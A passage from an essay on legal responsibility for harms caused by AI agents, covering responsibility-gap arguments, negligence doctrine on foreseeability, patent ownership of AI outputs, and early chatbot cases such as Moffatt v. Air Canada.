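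In another footnote, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, which is most of a negligence claim. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Someone can hesitate to blame any engineer for the executive's lost morning and still think the company should pay for it.

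Matthias was mainly worried about machines that rewrite themselves while in use. Most large models today keep the same weights after release, so a developer can test the same model that customers will get. But customers will give it a far wider range of tasks than anyone ever gave a lift, which makes its outputs harder to anticipate.

### Replies that look to earlier choices

Matthias's critics mostly answer that somebody made a choice before the machine did anything. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, base responsibility on the decision to use the system. They accept that a responsible person must have helped cause the harm, been able to weigh the options, and had the relevant knowledge, but deny that the person must also have kept control afterwards. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures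 a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. They compare a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon with an officer who arms a child soldier.

On knowledge, Lauwaert and Oimann point out that the user of a driverless car cannot say when or where it will crash, but that "the kinds of accidents that can happen are not unlimited". Hitting a cyclist is one of them, and users ought to know this. This is in effect a foreseeability test, and Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may still be a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

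The epilepsy example fits a developer better than it fits the user, whom Lauwaert and Oimann call the most obvious culprit. The driver knows about a danger that other people on the road don't, whereas a passenger in a driverless car usually knows less about its faults than the company that tested it. The example is also persuasive partly because the driver was careless. If a doctor had said the seizures were under control, most people would judge the driver less harshly, although the driver still took a risk. Responsibility therefore also depends on whether the earlier choice was reasonable, given what the person knew.

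Others trace responsibility further back, to the people who built and released the system. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of the choices people made in designing and deploying it. For example, giving a household agent access to the stove without a rule about fire is a choice by the developer, however the agent later uses the stove.

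*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* attributes to Köhler and colleagues and to Tigard the worry that supposed responsibility gaps may simply be accidents. Matthias describes an accident in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and the public bears the loss. He would answer that learning machines will make such cases far more common. That may be true, but it replaces the puzzle about blame with the practical question of who should pay for a growing number of accidents.

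Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that this was bad luck and nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm owes such an account if they had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. When the lorry drives itself, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users may all owe one.

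This covers harms that no careful person would have prevented, but it requires very little. Kiener distinguishes answering for a harm from strict liability, and exempts people who took due care from both blame and payment. The parents would be owed many explanations but perhaps no money. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. Such a declaration would help the parents more if it included a promise to pay.

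### Where conception and foreseeability come apart

The chemist who asked an agent for a battery electrolyte allows a direct comparison, because both tests can apply to the same formula. The chemist probably did not conceive the formula. Now suppose the mixture catches fire and burns a colleague. The chemist did not have this mixture or this fire in mind, but many battery electrolytes burn, and anyone who mixes an untried one can expect that it might.

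Ignorance also has different effects under the two tests. The less the chemist knew about the formula in advance, the weaker the claim to have invented it. But a chemist who knows that they do not understand a mixture has a reason to make a small amount first and wear goggles. Similarly, a developer's statement that nobody can predict what its agent will do helps to show that no employee conceived the agent's outputs, but it also suggests that the company should have watched the agent more closely.

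Finding that an invention has no inventor also has different consequences from finding that nobody is liable for an injury. If an invention has no inventor and someone publishes it, anyone may use it, so even a mistaken refusal of a patent usually benefits many people. The company that paid for the search loses the exclusive right it hoped for, though it can still sell the product or keep the formula secret. If nobody is held liable for the fire, rightly or wrongly, the burned colleague bears the whole loss, apart from whatever insurance or a public health service covers.

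These differences follow from what each body of law is for. Patents reward inventors and get them to disclose what they found, and the public pays through higher prices for about twenty years. Courts have good reason to refuse that reward where no human did the inventing. Damages compensate the injured and give people a reason to take care. A conception test for liability would compensate almost nobody whom an AI system injured, and it would discourage care by favouring the developer that ran the fewest tests and so had the fewest harms in mind. Judges in negligence cases avoid this result by asking what a reasonable developer would have known.

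Making people pay for a kind of harm that nobody could have thought of may not make them more careful, because nobody can take a specific precaution against it. It could still lead them to release fewer experimental systems, or to release them more slowly. This argument about deterrence supports some limit on liability based on foresight, but not a test as narrow as conception. The aim of compensating victims weighs against such a limit, because a person burned in an unforeseeable accident needs treatment as much as a person burned in a foreseeable one.

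### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published a result about HAWK that allows a comparison on real facts. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or file comes from its claimed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden staff designed it to stay secure against future quantum computers. It was a candidate to become an American standard.

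Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The main idea came from messages between two agents, one of which had at first rejected it as infeasible.

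American courts do not allow patents on mathematics as such, so the attack itself may not be patentable. Even if it were, the researcher's search would probably fall short of conception. The researcher was looking for a weakness in HAWK without knowing what it would be, and on Anthropic's account, no person contributed anything closer to the attack than that. The company's second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, is an even clearer example. The model's early runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find. After that, the researcher's main contribution was to tell the model, several times, to aim for something new and worth publishing. Those instructions suggest that the researcher expected a discovery but had no idea what it would be.

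Suppose that banks had already been using HAWK, that Anthropic had published the attack without warning anyone, and that criminals had used it to forge customers' signatures. Anthropic could hardly say that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. It had set a model to look for weaknesses, and people worry about weaknesses in signature schemes because criminals may exploit them. Anthropic describes the attack on HAWK as an expected result, since the purpose of the standards competition is to find weaknesses in the candidates before anyone deploys them. It also writes that researchers should consider how to react if a model finds a flaw in a system that people already rely on. Anthropic's aim was too general to count as conceiving the attack, but it was specific enough for the company to foresee that the model might find one and that somebody might misuse it.

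That would not by itself make Anthropic liable, because the customers would also have to prove carelessness, and the real events suggest Anthropic was careful. Nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the public announcement with them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

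The case would be harder if the researcher had only asked for a way to make HAWK run faster and the model had instead found a way to break it, because nobody would have had a weakness in mind, even in general terms. A court would have to consider what a reasonable developer would have known about the model, and Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview could find flaws in cryptographic software. A developer whose model had never shown that skill would have a much better defence.

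### Can anyone separate the human part from the machine's?

The comparison so far has assumed that one can tell the researcher's contribution from the model's. Mukherjee and Chang, in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think that this will often be impossible, and that tests of origin therefore fail in patent, copyright and tort.

Mukherjee and Chang's main example is a research agent. The user chooses a topic, and the agent chooses the sources and how to weigh them. It learns from the user's reactions that she prefers peer-reviewed articles, or likes comparisons with foreign law, and begins to supply them unasked. She also picks up ideas and phrases from its drafts. A good idea in the final report may have come from the agent imitating her or from her following the agent. A log of their messages records who wrote what and when, but Mukherjee and Chang argue that it cannot show where an idea came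 from, a condition they call unmappability.

The conception test complicates ownership. An artist named Allen sought copyright in *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times and had edited the result. The Copyright Office required him to disclaim the parts that AI had generated, and refused to register the picture when he would not. A team that steers a drug-discovery system towards a new molecule may also find it hard to establish who conceived it.

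Mukherjee and Chang argue that courts can assign liability in tort as long as either the user controls the output or the manufacturer can foresee how people will use the product. Agents weaken both the user's control and the manufacturer's foresight. Mukherjee and Chang describe a hiring agent that develops a discriminatory pattern, which may have come from the training data, the employer's settings or the agent's own adaptation. They fear that nobody will be held responsible for the harm, even though the employer profits from the agent.

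One objection is that tort law does not need to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. A patent office must find the originator because the patent belongs to the originator, but an injured person has to show that the defendant's carelessness helped to cause the injury, even if a machine helped to cause it too. Kiener illustrates this with two assassins whose bullets kill only in combination. Each partly causes the whole death, and each can be held responsible for all of it. Courts can also assign liability when the cause is uncertain. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable because neither could show that the other's shot had hit him.

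Mukherjee and Chang's own examples tend to support the objection. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Federal investigators identified more than one cause. The safety driver had failed to watch the road, and Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk had contributed. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber, and the legal consequences fell on the driver. This may well be unfair, and Mukherjee and Chang use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. But an unfair division of blame does not show that nobody could trace the causes. In the case of the hiring agent, Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that American anti-discrimination law already makes employers liable for the unequal effects of such tools, even when a vendor built them. A rejected applicant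 therefore does not need to find out where the bias came from.

A narrower version of Mukherjee and Chang's worry still holds. A negligence claimant must show that a particular failure made a difference, for instance that another month of testing would have prevented the fire. When an agent may act differently on every run, the developer can reply that the fire might have happened anyway. This is a serious problem of proof, but it concerns the effect of the developer's carelessness and does not require anyone to divide the output between human and machine. Mukherjee and Chang seem to accept this in *Operational Agency*, which offers courts a method for tracing culpability to particular people. In their earlier article, they mentioned such a method only as a more conservative alternative to their main proposal, which is to stop looking for origins and allocate both rights and responsibility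 by who runs the process and controls its risks.

### No owner, but someone liable

If courts reject the transfer argument, a company could be denied ownership of what its AI system produces and still have to pay for the damage. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led the legal campaign for Thaler's patent applications, would avoid this by treating human and machine acts alike in both patent and tort law, a principle he calls AI legal neutrality in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). Under this principle, an invention that would deserve a patent if a person had made it should get one when a machine makes it, with the machine named as inventor and its owner holding the patent. In tort, when a machine does a job that people used to do, a court should ask whether it behaved as a reasonable person would have, and make the supplier pay if it did not. Abbott objects that under present law a human driver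 pays only for carelessness while the maker of a driverless car may face strict liability, which could discourage people from replacing bad drivers with safer machines.

Abbott's principle does not support the transfer argument, because it judges what the machine did and makes what its designers imagined much less important. A reasonable person would not run an engine all night in a closed garage below a sleeping family, so Calo's manufacturer would probably lose under this principle. The principle has two weaknesses. A victim gets no compensation when the machine behaved as well as a careful human, even if the manufacturer could cheaply have made it safer. The principle also needs a human standard for comparison, and no human does a job quite like that of several hundred agents searching a database overnight. The courts that heard the DABUS cases have also rejected the part of the principle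 that concerns patents.

An AI output can have no owner while someone is still liable for it. The best argument that this is inconsistent begins with fairness. A company might apply for a patent on an invention its AI system produced and learn that none of its employees conceived it. If the same system then injured somebody, the company would learn that it is responsible for the system's actions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that the law should "speak with one voice", and the company could argue that here it does not. The company could also argue that if it must pay for every bad surprise and share every good one with its competitors, it will build fewer experimental systems than would be good for everyone, including systems that look for new medicines. Mukherjee and Chang also link ownership to responsibility. They object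 to a special property right in AI outputs partly because someone could then own an output without having any duty to warn people about it or recall it.

The best argument against the charge of inconsistency is that owning an idea and being responsible for a danger have always been separate matters, so the company can answer them differently. Walter Beineke could not patent the white oaks he found. But if a rotten branch had fallen from one of them onto a visitor, the owner of the yard where it grew might well have had to pay, regardless of who conceived the tree. The duty comes from having charge of something that can hurt people. A company that runs an AI agent has charge of it, and can profit from it without a patent by selling access or reaching the market first.

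The second case is stronger. The law treats the oak's owner consistently, since anyone else would also get no patent for finding the tree and would owe the same care while keeping it. The economic complaint has more substance, because a company that bears all the losses and keeps only some of the gains may be too cautious. But it would be odd to make the person with the burns bear the loss when a legislature that took the complaint seriously could give such companies better patent rights or subsidise the research.

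## How negligence law treats harm that nobody foresaw

Under negligence law, anyone in charge of an AI system must take reasonable care that it does not hurt people, but they usually have to guard only against foreseeable harm. A developer whose agent did something nobody expected will argue that the harm was not foreseeable. Whether that argument works depends mostly on how generally the court describes the harm, and partly on whether a judge or a jury describes it.

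Limiting liability to foreseeable harm is an old idea. Owen (2009) quotes Baron Pollock, an English judge, who thought in 1850 that nobody should have to pay for consequences "which no reasonable man would expect to follow from his conduct". Owen defends this limit on moral grounds, arguing that a harmful act is not wrong if the person could not possibly have contemplated the harm.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

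Foreseeability can come up under duty, breach and proximate cause. If the resident burned in the stove fire sues the developer of the household agent, a judge decides duty. A jury usually decides breach, based on how likely and serious the foreseeable harms were and what the developer could have done about them. The jury also decides proximate cause, which depends on whether burns were among the harms whose risk made the developer's conduct careless.

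Breach depends on all the foreseeable dangers of the developer's conduct, not only the harm that occurred. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. At this stage, the resident need not show that anyone could have foreseen a stove fire, only that releasing the agent without checks was careless given everything it might foreseeably do, including flooding the bathroom or unlocking the front door. Jurors have the difficult task of judging this by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, and not by how things turned out.

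If a judge finds that the developer owed no duty, the case ends before a jury hears it, so developers have good reason to raise foreseeability as early as they can.

### The two opinions in Palsgraf

The best-known American case on unforeseen harm began on a railway platform in New York. Two guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they dislodged his parcel, which was about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales injured a waiting passenger, Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled for the railway by four votes to three.

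Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, wrote for the majority that the guards may have wronged the parcel's owner, but nothing about the parcel suggested danger to somebody standing so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed", he wrote, and since no careful person would have perceived a risk to Palsgraf, the railway owed her no duty. He added a qualification that matters for AI, which is that a person who launches a force known to be destructive may still be liable even if it takes an unexpected path. A defendant need not have had notice of the particular way an accident would happen.

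Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, so a person who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether they hit another car or miss it by an inch. He left the limit on liability to proximate cause, and called that limit "practical politics" rather than logic. He conceded that few people would expect a falling parcel to hurt someone as far away as Palsgraf was. But taking the explosion as given, he thought a sensible person would consider an injury to someone 25 or 30 feet away very likely.

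The two judges would probably both find for the resident with the burning stove, but for different reasons. Cardozo would consider what the developer could foresee when it released the agent, and the person in whose house an agent works is the most obvious person it might hurt. A passer-by injured when the kitchen window blew out would have a weaker claim. Andrews would start from the moment the stove came on. A fire is easy to foresee from that point, so it would hardly matter how strange the agent's reasons were. If judges generally reasoned this way about AI systems, the unpredictability of the models would rarely help a defendant.

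*Palsgraf Revisited*, an article by the torts scholar William Prosser, counts thirteen judges who ruled on the case at its various stages. Seven sided with Palsgraf, at least on whether a jury should decide her claim. She lost because four of the other six formed the majority on the highest court.

### What American states do with duty

Cardi later read duty decisions from every American jurisdiction and reported in 2011 that foreseeability was "nearly ubiquitous" in them. According to Abungu's summary, the courts divided about equally over whether to consider the foreseeability of the harm, of the harm to this plaintiff, of the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most looked closely at the plaintiff's own injury, and only a handful consistently asked generally whether conduct of this sort creates a certain range of danger.

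The American Law Institute is a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law. In its Third Restatement of Torts in 2010, it recommended removing foreseeability from the question of duty and leaving it to the jury under breach. Judges could still refuse to recognise a duty, but they would have to give a policy reason other than foreseeability. Steenson reports in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (2023) that Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska have accepted the change, while Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have refused it, mostly because it conflicted with their settled law.

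A 2014 New Mexico case illustrates the difference this makes. A truck had crashed through the glass front of a medical clinic in a shopping centre, killing and injuring people inside, and the victims argued that the owner should have put up barriers and speed bumps. The trial judge dismissed the claims because the accident was unforeseeable. The state's Supreme Court reversed, and told judges to put aside their own opinion of such cases and imagine what twelve citizens of varied backgrounds might find. Under that standard, a developer in New Mexico could not have the stove case dismissed for lack of duty just by persuading a judge that nobody could have expected the agent to behave as it did.

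Even courts that accepted the change have not applied it fully. Steenson describes a 2021 Arizona case in which a student shot another student off campus. The judges examined whether the shooter had posed a danger to her before she left school, but refused to consider his earlier violence, saying that this would bring foreseeability back into duty. Steenson calls this "selective foreseeability".

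Whether a judge or a jury decides foreseeability may matter more than whether it is treated as part of duty or proximate cause. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test*, Edwards (2024) compared accidental deaths, infant mortality and the number of new tort cases across states with different rules. He found little sign that moving foreseeability between duty and proximate cause had any effect, but accidental deaths and infant mortality rose in states where judges decide it. One possible explanation is that defendants take less care where judges can dismiss claims early. But the finding is a statistical association, and states differ in many ways that affect infant mortality, so more evidence is needed to show that the rule caused the increases.

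### The Carroll Towing comparison

If a case gets as far as breach, the question is whether the defendant took enough care. The most widely taught account of how much is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner was careless depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that somebody should have been aboard during working hours.

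Suppose a developer could make its household agent ask permission before switching on anything that gets hot. The check would cost $2 per home each year, counting the programming and the nuisance to residents, and it would prevent every fire the agent would otherwise start this way. These fires cause $1 million of injury and damage on average. If one home in 200,000 would have one each year without the check, the expected loss is $5 per home, and leaving out the check is careless. If the figure is one home in a million, the expected loss is $1, and the developer can reasonably leave it out.

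Steenson mentions that a Texas judge, Don Willett, illustrated the comparison with a speech from the film *Fight Club*. In the speech, a carmaker multiplies the number of cars by their failure rate and the average settlement, and recalls the cars only if a recall would cost less than the total. Hand's comparison uses the victims' losses instead of the company's settlement payments, and the two amounts can differ greatly if many victims settle for little or never sue.

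Now suppose that nobody at the household-agent company ever thought about stoves, so the engineers never estimated P. The jury would use the probability that a reasonable engineer would have estimated, rather than treating P as zero. A reasonable engineer would at least have read the list of devices that the agent could control. So the jury may still be able to assign a probability to an event that nobody imagined, if somebody ought to have imagined it.

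Comparing a precaution's cost with the expected loss gives no answer for a single event that no reasonable engineer would have listed, because nobody has a figure for that loss. But many precautions guard against a whole group of accidents, and engineers can use past records to estimate roughly what the unlisted ones cost. Suppose they list ten ways an agent could cause damage through household devices, each with an expected loss of ten cents per home each year. The total is $1, so a general check costing $2 per home each year looks like a waste. But if records from earlier agents show that unlisted accidents cost a further $1.50 per home each year, the total rises to $2.50 and the check is worth having.

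Insurers use past records to estimate how often accidents will happen, without predicting each one. The same reasoning is a good answer to a developer who pleads that it could not have known what its agent would do, but the developer of a new kind of agent may not have the necessary records. The claimant also still has difficulty showing proximate cause, because "an accident we had not thought of" is not obviously a kind of harm.

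### The kind of harm and the way it happened

English and Commonwealth judges have used cases about fire to work out much of what counts as a kind of harm. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where welders were at work. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, but let it resume after making enquiries and concluding that the oil would not burn on water. Molten metal then set light to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, ruled that the ship's operator did not have to pay. The operator could foresee that oil would foul the slipways, but the trial judge had found that it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn. The Privy Council rejected an older English rule, on which Andrews had relied in *Palsgraf*,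 that would have made a careless defendant pay for every direct consequence.

The owners of two ships at the wharf sued separately over the same fire and won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known that such oil could catch fire on water, though only in exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council held that he should not have ignored even a small risk when stopping the spill would have cost nothing, which is much the same reasoning as Hand's. The wharf's owner had a reason not to bring such evidence in its own suit, because its welders had kept working beside the oil and had been careless too if the fire was foreseeable. A business that sues a developer over something its AI agent did could easily face the same problem, because evidence that the developer should have expected the behaviour may also show that the business should have.

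*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) established that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore with one of the lamps. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because the explosion was unforeseeable. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child.

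*United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), from Mississippi, has stranger facts but is easier to decide. A nineteen-year-old was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded, killing the worker. His employer had to pay because letting someone use petrol near an open flame was careless, however the fire reached the petrol.

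The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a cauldron of molten chemicals. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The heat had changed the cover chemically and made it give off steam, which nobody in the industry knew could happen. The court ruled for the employer, although burns from a splash were foreseeable and the same liquid burned the man.

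*Doughty* is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, and many lawyers think it was wrongly decided. The best explanation for the different outcomes is probably that everybody knew paraffin lamps could burn people, whereas the eruption in *Doughty* came from a danger nobody knew about. If so, *Doughty* is the best precedent for a developer whose model has a harmful ability that no one had found in any model. It would help a developer much less if the model used a known ability in an unexpected setting.

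Claimants have a better precedent in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), which Abungu cites among the English decisions that favour people with physical injuries. A council had left a rotting boat on the grounds of some flats. Two teenagers propped it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that a child might fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords restored the award, and Lord Hoffmann observed that nobody should underestimate how ingenious children are at finding unexpected ways to hurt themselves. Developers train agents to find their own routes to a goal, so they too should expect some routes they had not thought of. The analogy is limited, though, because the council was dealing with a particular boat and knew roughly how such a boat could injure a child.

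American law is broadly similar. Abungu warns that a claim may fail under proximate cause if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, but the case Abungu cites for this favoured the claimant. A collision sent a railway engine out of control around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

### Calo's garage at three levels of description

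The courts in these decisions did not say exactly how general the description of a harm should be. In the mid-twentieth century, the torts scholar Clarence Morris divided foreseeability cases into typical accidents that any jury would call foreseeable, freak accidents that no jury would, and a large majority in between. According to *Foreseeability Conventions*, Morris thought that a detailed description makes an accident in that majority unforeseeable, a general one makes it foreseeable, and no legal authority determines which the court should use.

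Calo's story of the hybrid car that poisons a sleeping household shows the problem well. A lawyer could truthfully describe the accident in any of these ways:

1. A car injured somebody.
2. A car that could start its own engine ran it in a closed garage, and the exhaust poisoned the people in the house.
3. A month after the cars went on sale, software that was experimenting with fuel efficiency worked out that it should start each day with a full battery, and it ran the engine all night to charge it.

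The precedents support the second description, which includes the source of danger and the type of injury but not how the software came to cause it. Every carmaker expects the accident in the first description, so if courts used that one, foreseeability would exclude almost no harm that a car can cause. Nobody could have predicted the accident in the third, so under that one almost no victim of a learning machine could win, and the young man's family in the rat case could not have won either.

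Calo's manufacturer also seems to accept the second description, since it pleads that it did not foresee asphyxiation by any route. Under that description the defence is weak, because the danger of running an engine in a closed garage is well known, unlike the eruption in *Doughty*. The family should probably win.

*Foreseeability Conventions* argues that judges handle Morris's problem by following habits that differ between fields of law. In contract cases, they describe the loss in detail. In the classic case, *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered a crankshaft late, and the miller could recover his lost profits only if he had told the carrier about the special circumstances. Judges are also specific in criminal cases, because punishment is harsh. A dust explosion in a New York chewing-gum factory killed six workers. The owners had known of the danger,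 but the court threw out the criminal charges because that particular explosion was not foreseeable enough. In tort cases, where the aims include compensation and safety, judges usually describe the harm more generally. A court could therefore find an accident with an AI agent foreseeable when an injured family sues the developer, but not when a prosecutor charges the developer over the same accident.

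Judges sometimes apply a fixed rule instead of deciding what was foreseeable. In 1959 a badly moored cargo ship broke loose on the Buffalo River and knocked a second ship free. The two ships jammed in a drawbridge, and the river flooded factories for miles upstream. The court made those responsible pay for the flooding, since careless mooring obviously endangers riverside property. It denied compensation to the owners of grain stuck in the harbour, because American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. That rule could matter more to AI developers than foreseeability, because an agent that works through a computer will often cost somebody money without touching a person or an object.

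Judges form habits like these over many similar cases. They have decided few cases about injuries caused by AI agents, so a lawyer cannot yet predict whether they will describe the stove accident as a household fire or a software fault.

### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu thinks courts should settle the matter in favour of injured people, at least at the duty stage. The argument builds on an idea from the law professor Andrew Selbst and colleagues, that engineers decide what to leave out of a design problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Selbst and colleagues call these decisions abstraction choices and regard them as decisions about responsibility as well as engineering.

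Abungu applies this to AI. Developers could build decision trees, rule-based systems or small networks, which people can understand, but they choose huge networks because those perform better. They could also write rules for more of an agent's decisions, but they reward success and let the system explore. In Abungu's view, these choices make AI agents opaque and independent, so developers should not be able to use either trait as an excuse.

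Abungu argues that developers who choose a very complex design also choose the unpredictability that comes with it, though some engineers would call that unpredictability a property of such models rather than a choice. Developers might also cite their spending on research into how their models work, but Abungu sees that research as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. American judges have often held that an industry's normal practice was careless, so it doesn't help developers that the whole industry builds models this way.

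The proposal that follows is narrower than the argument. It covers only physical or psychological injury, only highly autonomous agents and only claims against developers. Abungu sorts the states into three groups. Some, like Oregon, more or less presume a duty, and they need not change. States such as Iowa and Nebraska presume one but allow exceptions for reasons of policy, and they should keep the exceptions for extraordinary situations, such as threats to national security. The remaining states examine the particular facts before they recognise a duty. There, Abungu wants judges to treat any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. (Misalignment means that the agent acts against what people intended.)

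Abungu tests this with the example of a hospital that lets an agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state where judges decide whether there was a duty by looking at the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the case. Under the proposal, the judge would find a duty, and a jury would then consider whether the developer had been careful and whether the death was too remote a result.

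The argument about design choices is partly convincing. Nobody can build a hospital scheduler with the abilities of a modern agent out of a small decision tree. Abungu more or less accepts this in saying that the risks are inseparable from the benefits. The developers' real choice was whether to release an agent that nobody could fully predict, and where to let it act without supervision. That choice is a sound reason to make them take care, but a weaker reason to suppose that they could have had the same product without the unpredictability.

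It is also unclear how many claims the reform would save. Courts have long held that manufacturers owe a duty to people whom their products may injure. Even in Minnesota, where judges consider the specific facts when deciding duty, an appeals court in 2019 let a pedestrian sue 3M after a driver intoxicated from inhaling its aerosol dust remover hit her. The majority thought this kind of misuse was foreseeable, but one judge dissented because the link seemed too remote. New York, Abungu's example of a state that looks at particular facts, has sharply reduced the role of foreseeability in duty, according to *Foreseeability Conventions*. Abungu would also leave breach and proximate cause unchanged, so the developer of the hospital agent could tell the jury what it would otherwise have told the judge about the odd interaction.

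Abungu has a good precedent for making developers bear the consequences of their own opacity. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (California, 1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw how it happened or could show that a lifeguard would have saved them. The court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. By the same reasoning, a developer that kept no usable record of what its agent did should not benefit from its absence.

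### Whether a broad category makes everything foreseeable

Gabriel Weil wants judges to interpret foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific injury. Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only modest adjustments, because a claimant can already succeed if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

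Others, however, worry that the category of foreseeable harm could grow until it excludes nothing. Every developer knows that AI systems sometimes misbehave. If that knowledge is enough, every injury by an AI system is foreseeable, and negligence becomes, in effect, liability without fault. Curtis Karnow, a California judge who has written about robots and tort law, is among those who have raised this objection. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, writing about tort law in general, add that negligence liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to lead people to take extra precautions.

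The objection is strongest where a broad category decides the whole case. Abungu's category of injuries from misuse, misalignment and malfunction covers nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, but it settles only the question of duty. Weil's proposal is more vulnerable to the objection because it concerns proximate cause, the last point at which foreseeability can limit liability. The proposal is still workable if "general risk" means something as specific as fire from an unattended appliance, rather than just bad behaviour by software.

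A reasonable test of a category of harm is whether a developer could use it to choose a precaution. An engineer warned only that "AI may misbehave" would not know where to start. If the warning were that "an agent that controls heating appliances may start a fire," the engineer would know to put a check on the stove, even before the accident. This category covers an enormous number of different computations that might end with the stove on, but one check can stop a fire from any of them, so Esper and Keating's point applies with less force here.

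### Early AI cases and California's statute

The disputes that have reached judges so far concern what AI systems said, not physical damage such as fires. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, saying that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees.

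*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is good evidence that a deployer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its own software. It decides little about unforeseen harm, because a wrong answer is the failure an airline would most expect from a chatbot that answers questions about fares.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial judge decided in 2025, concerned a false statement that no OpenAI employee had written or knew about. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. The journalist soon found out that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued for defamation, which required him to show at least negligence.

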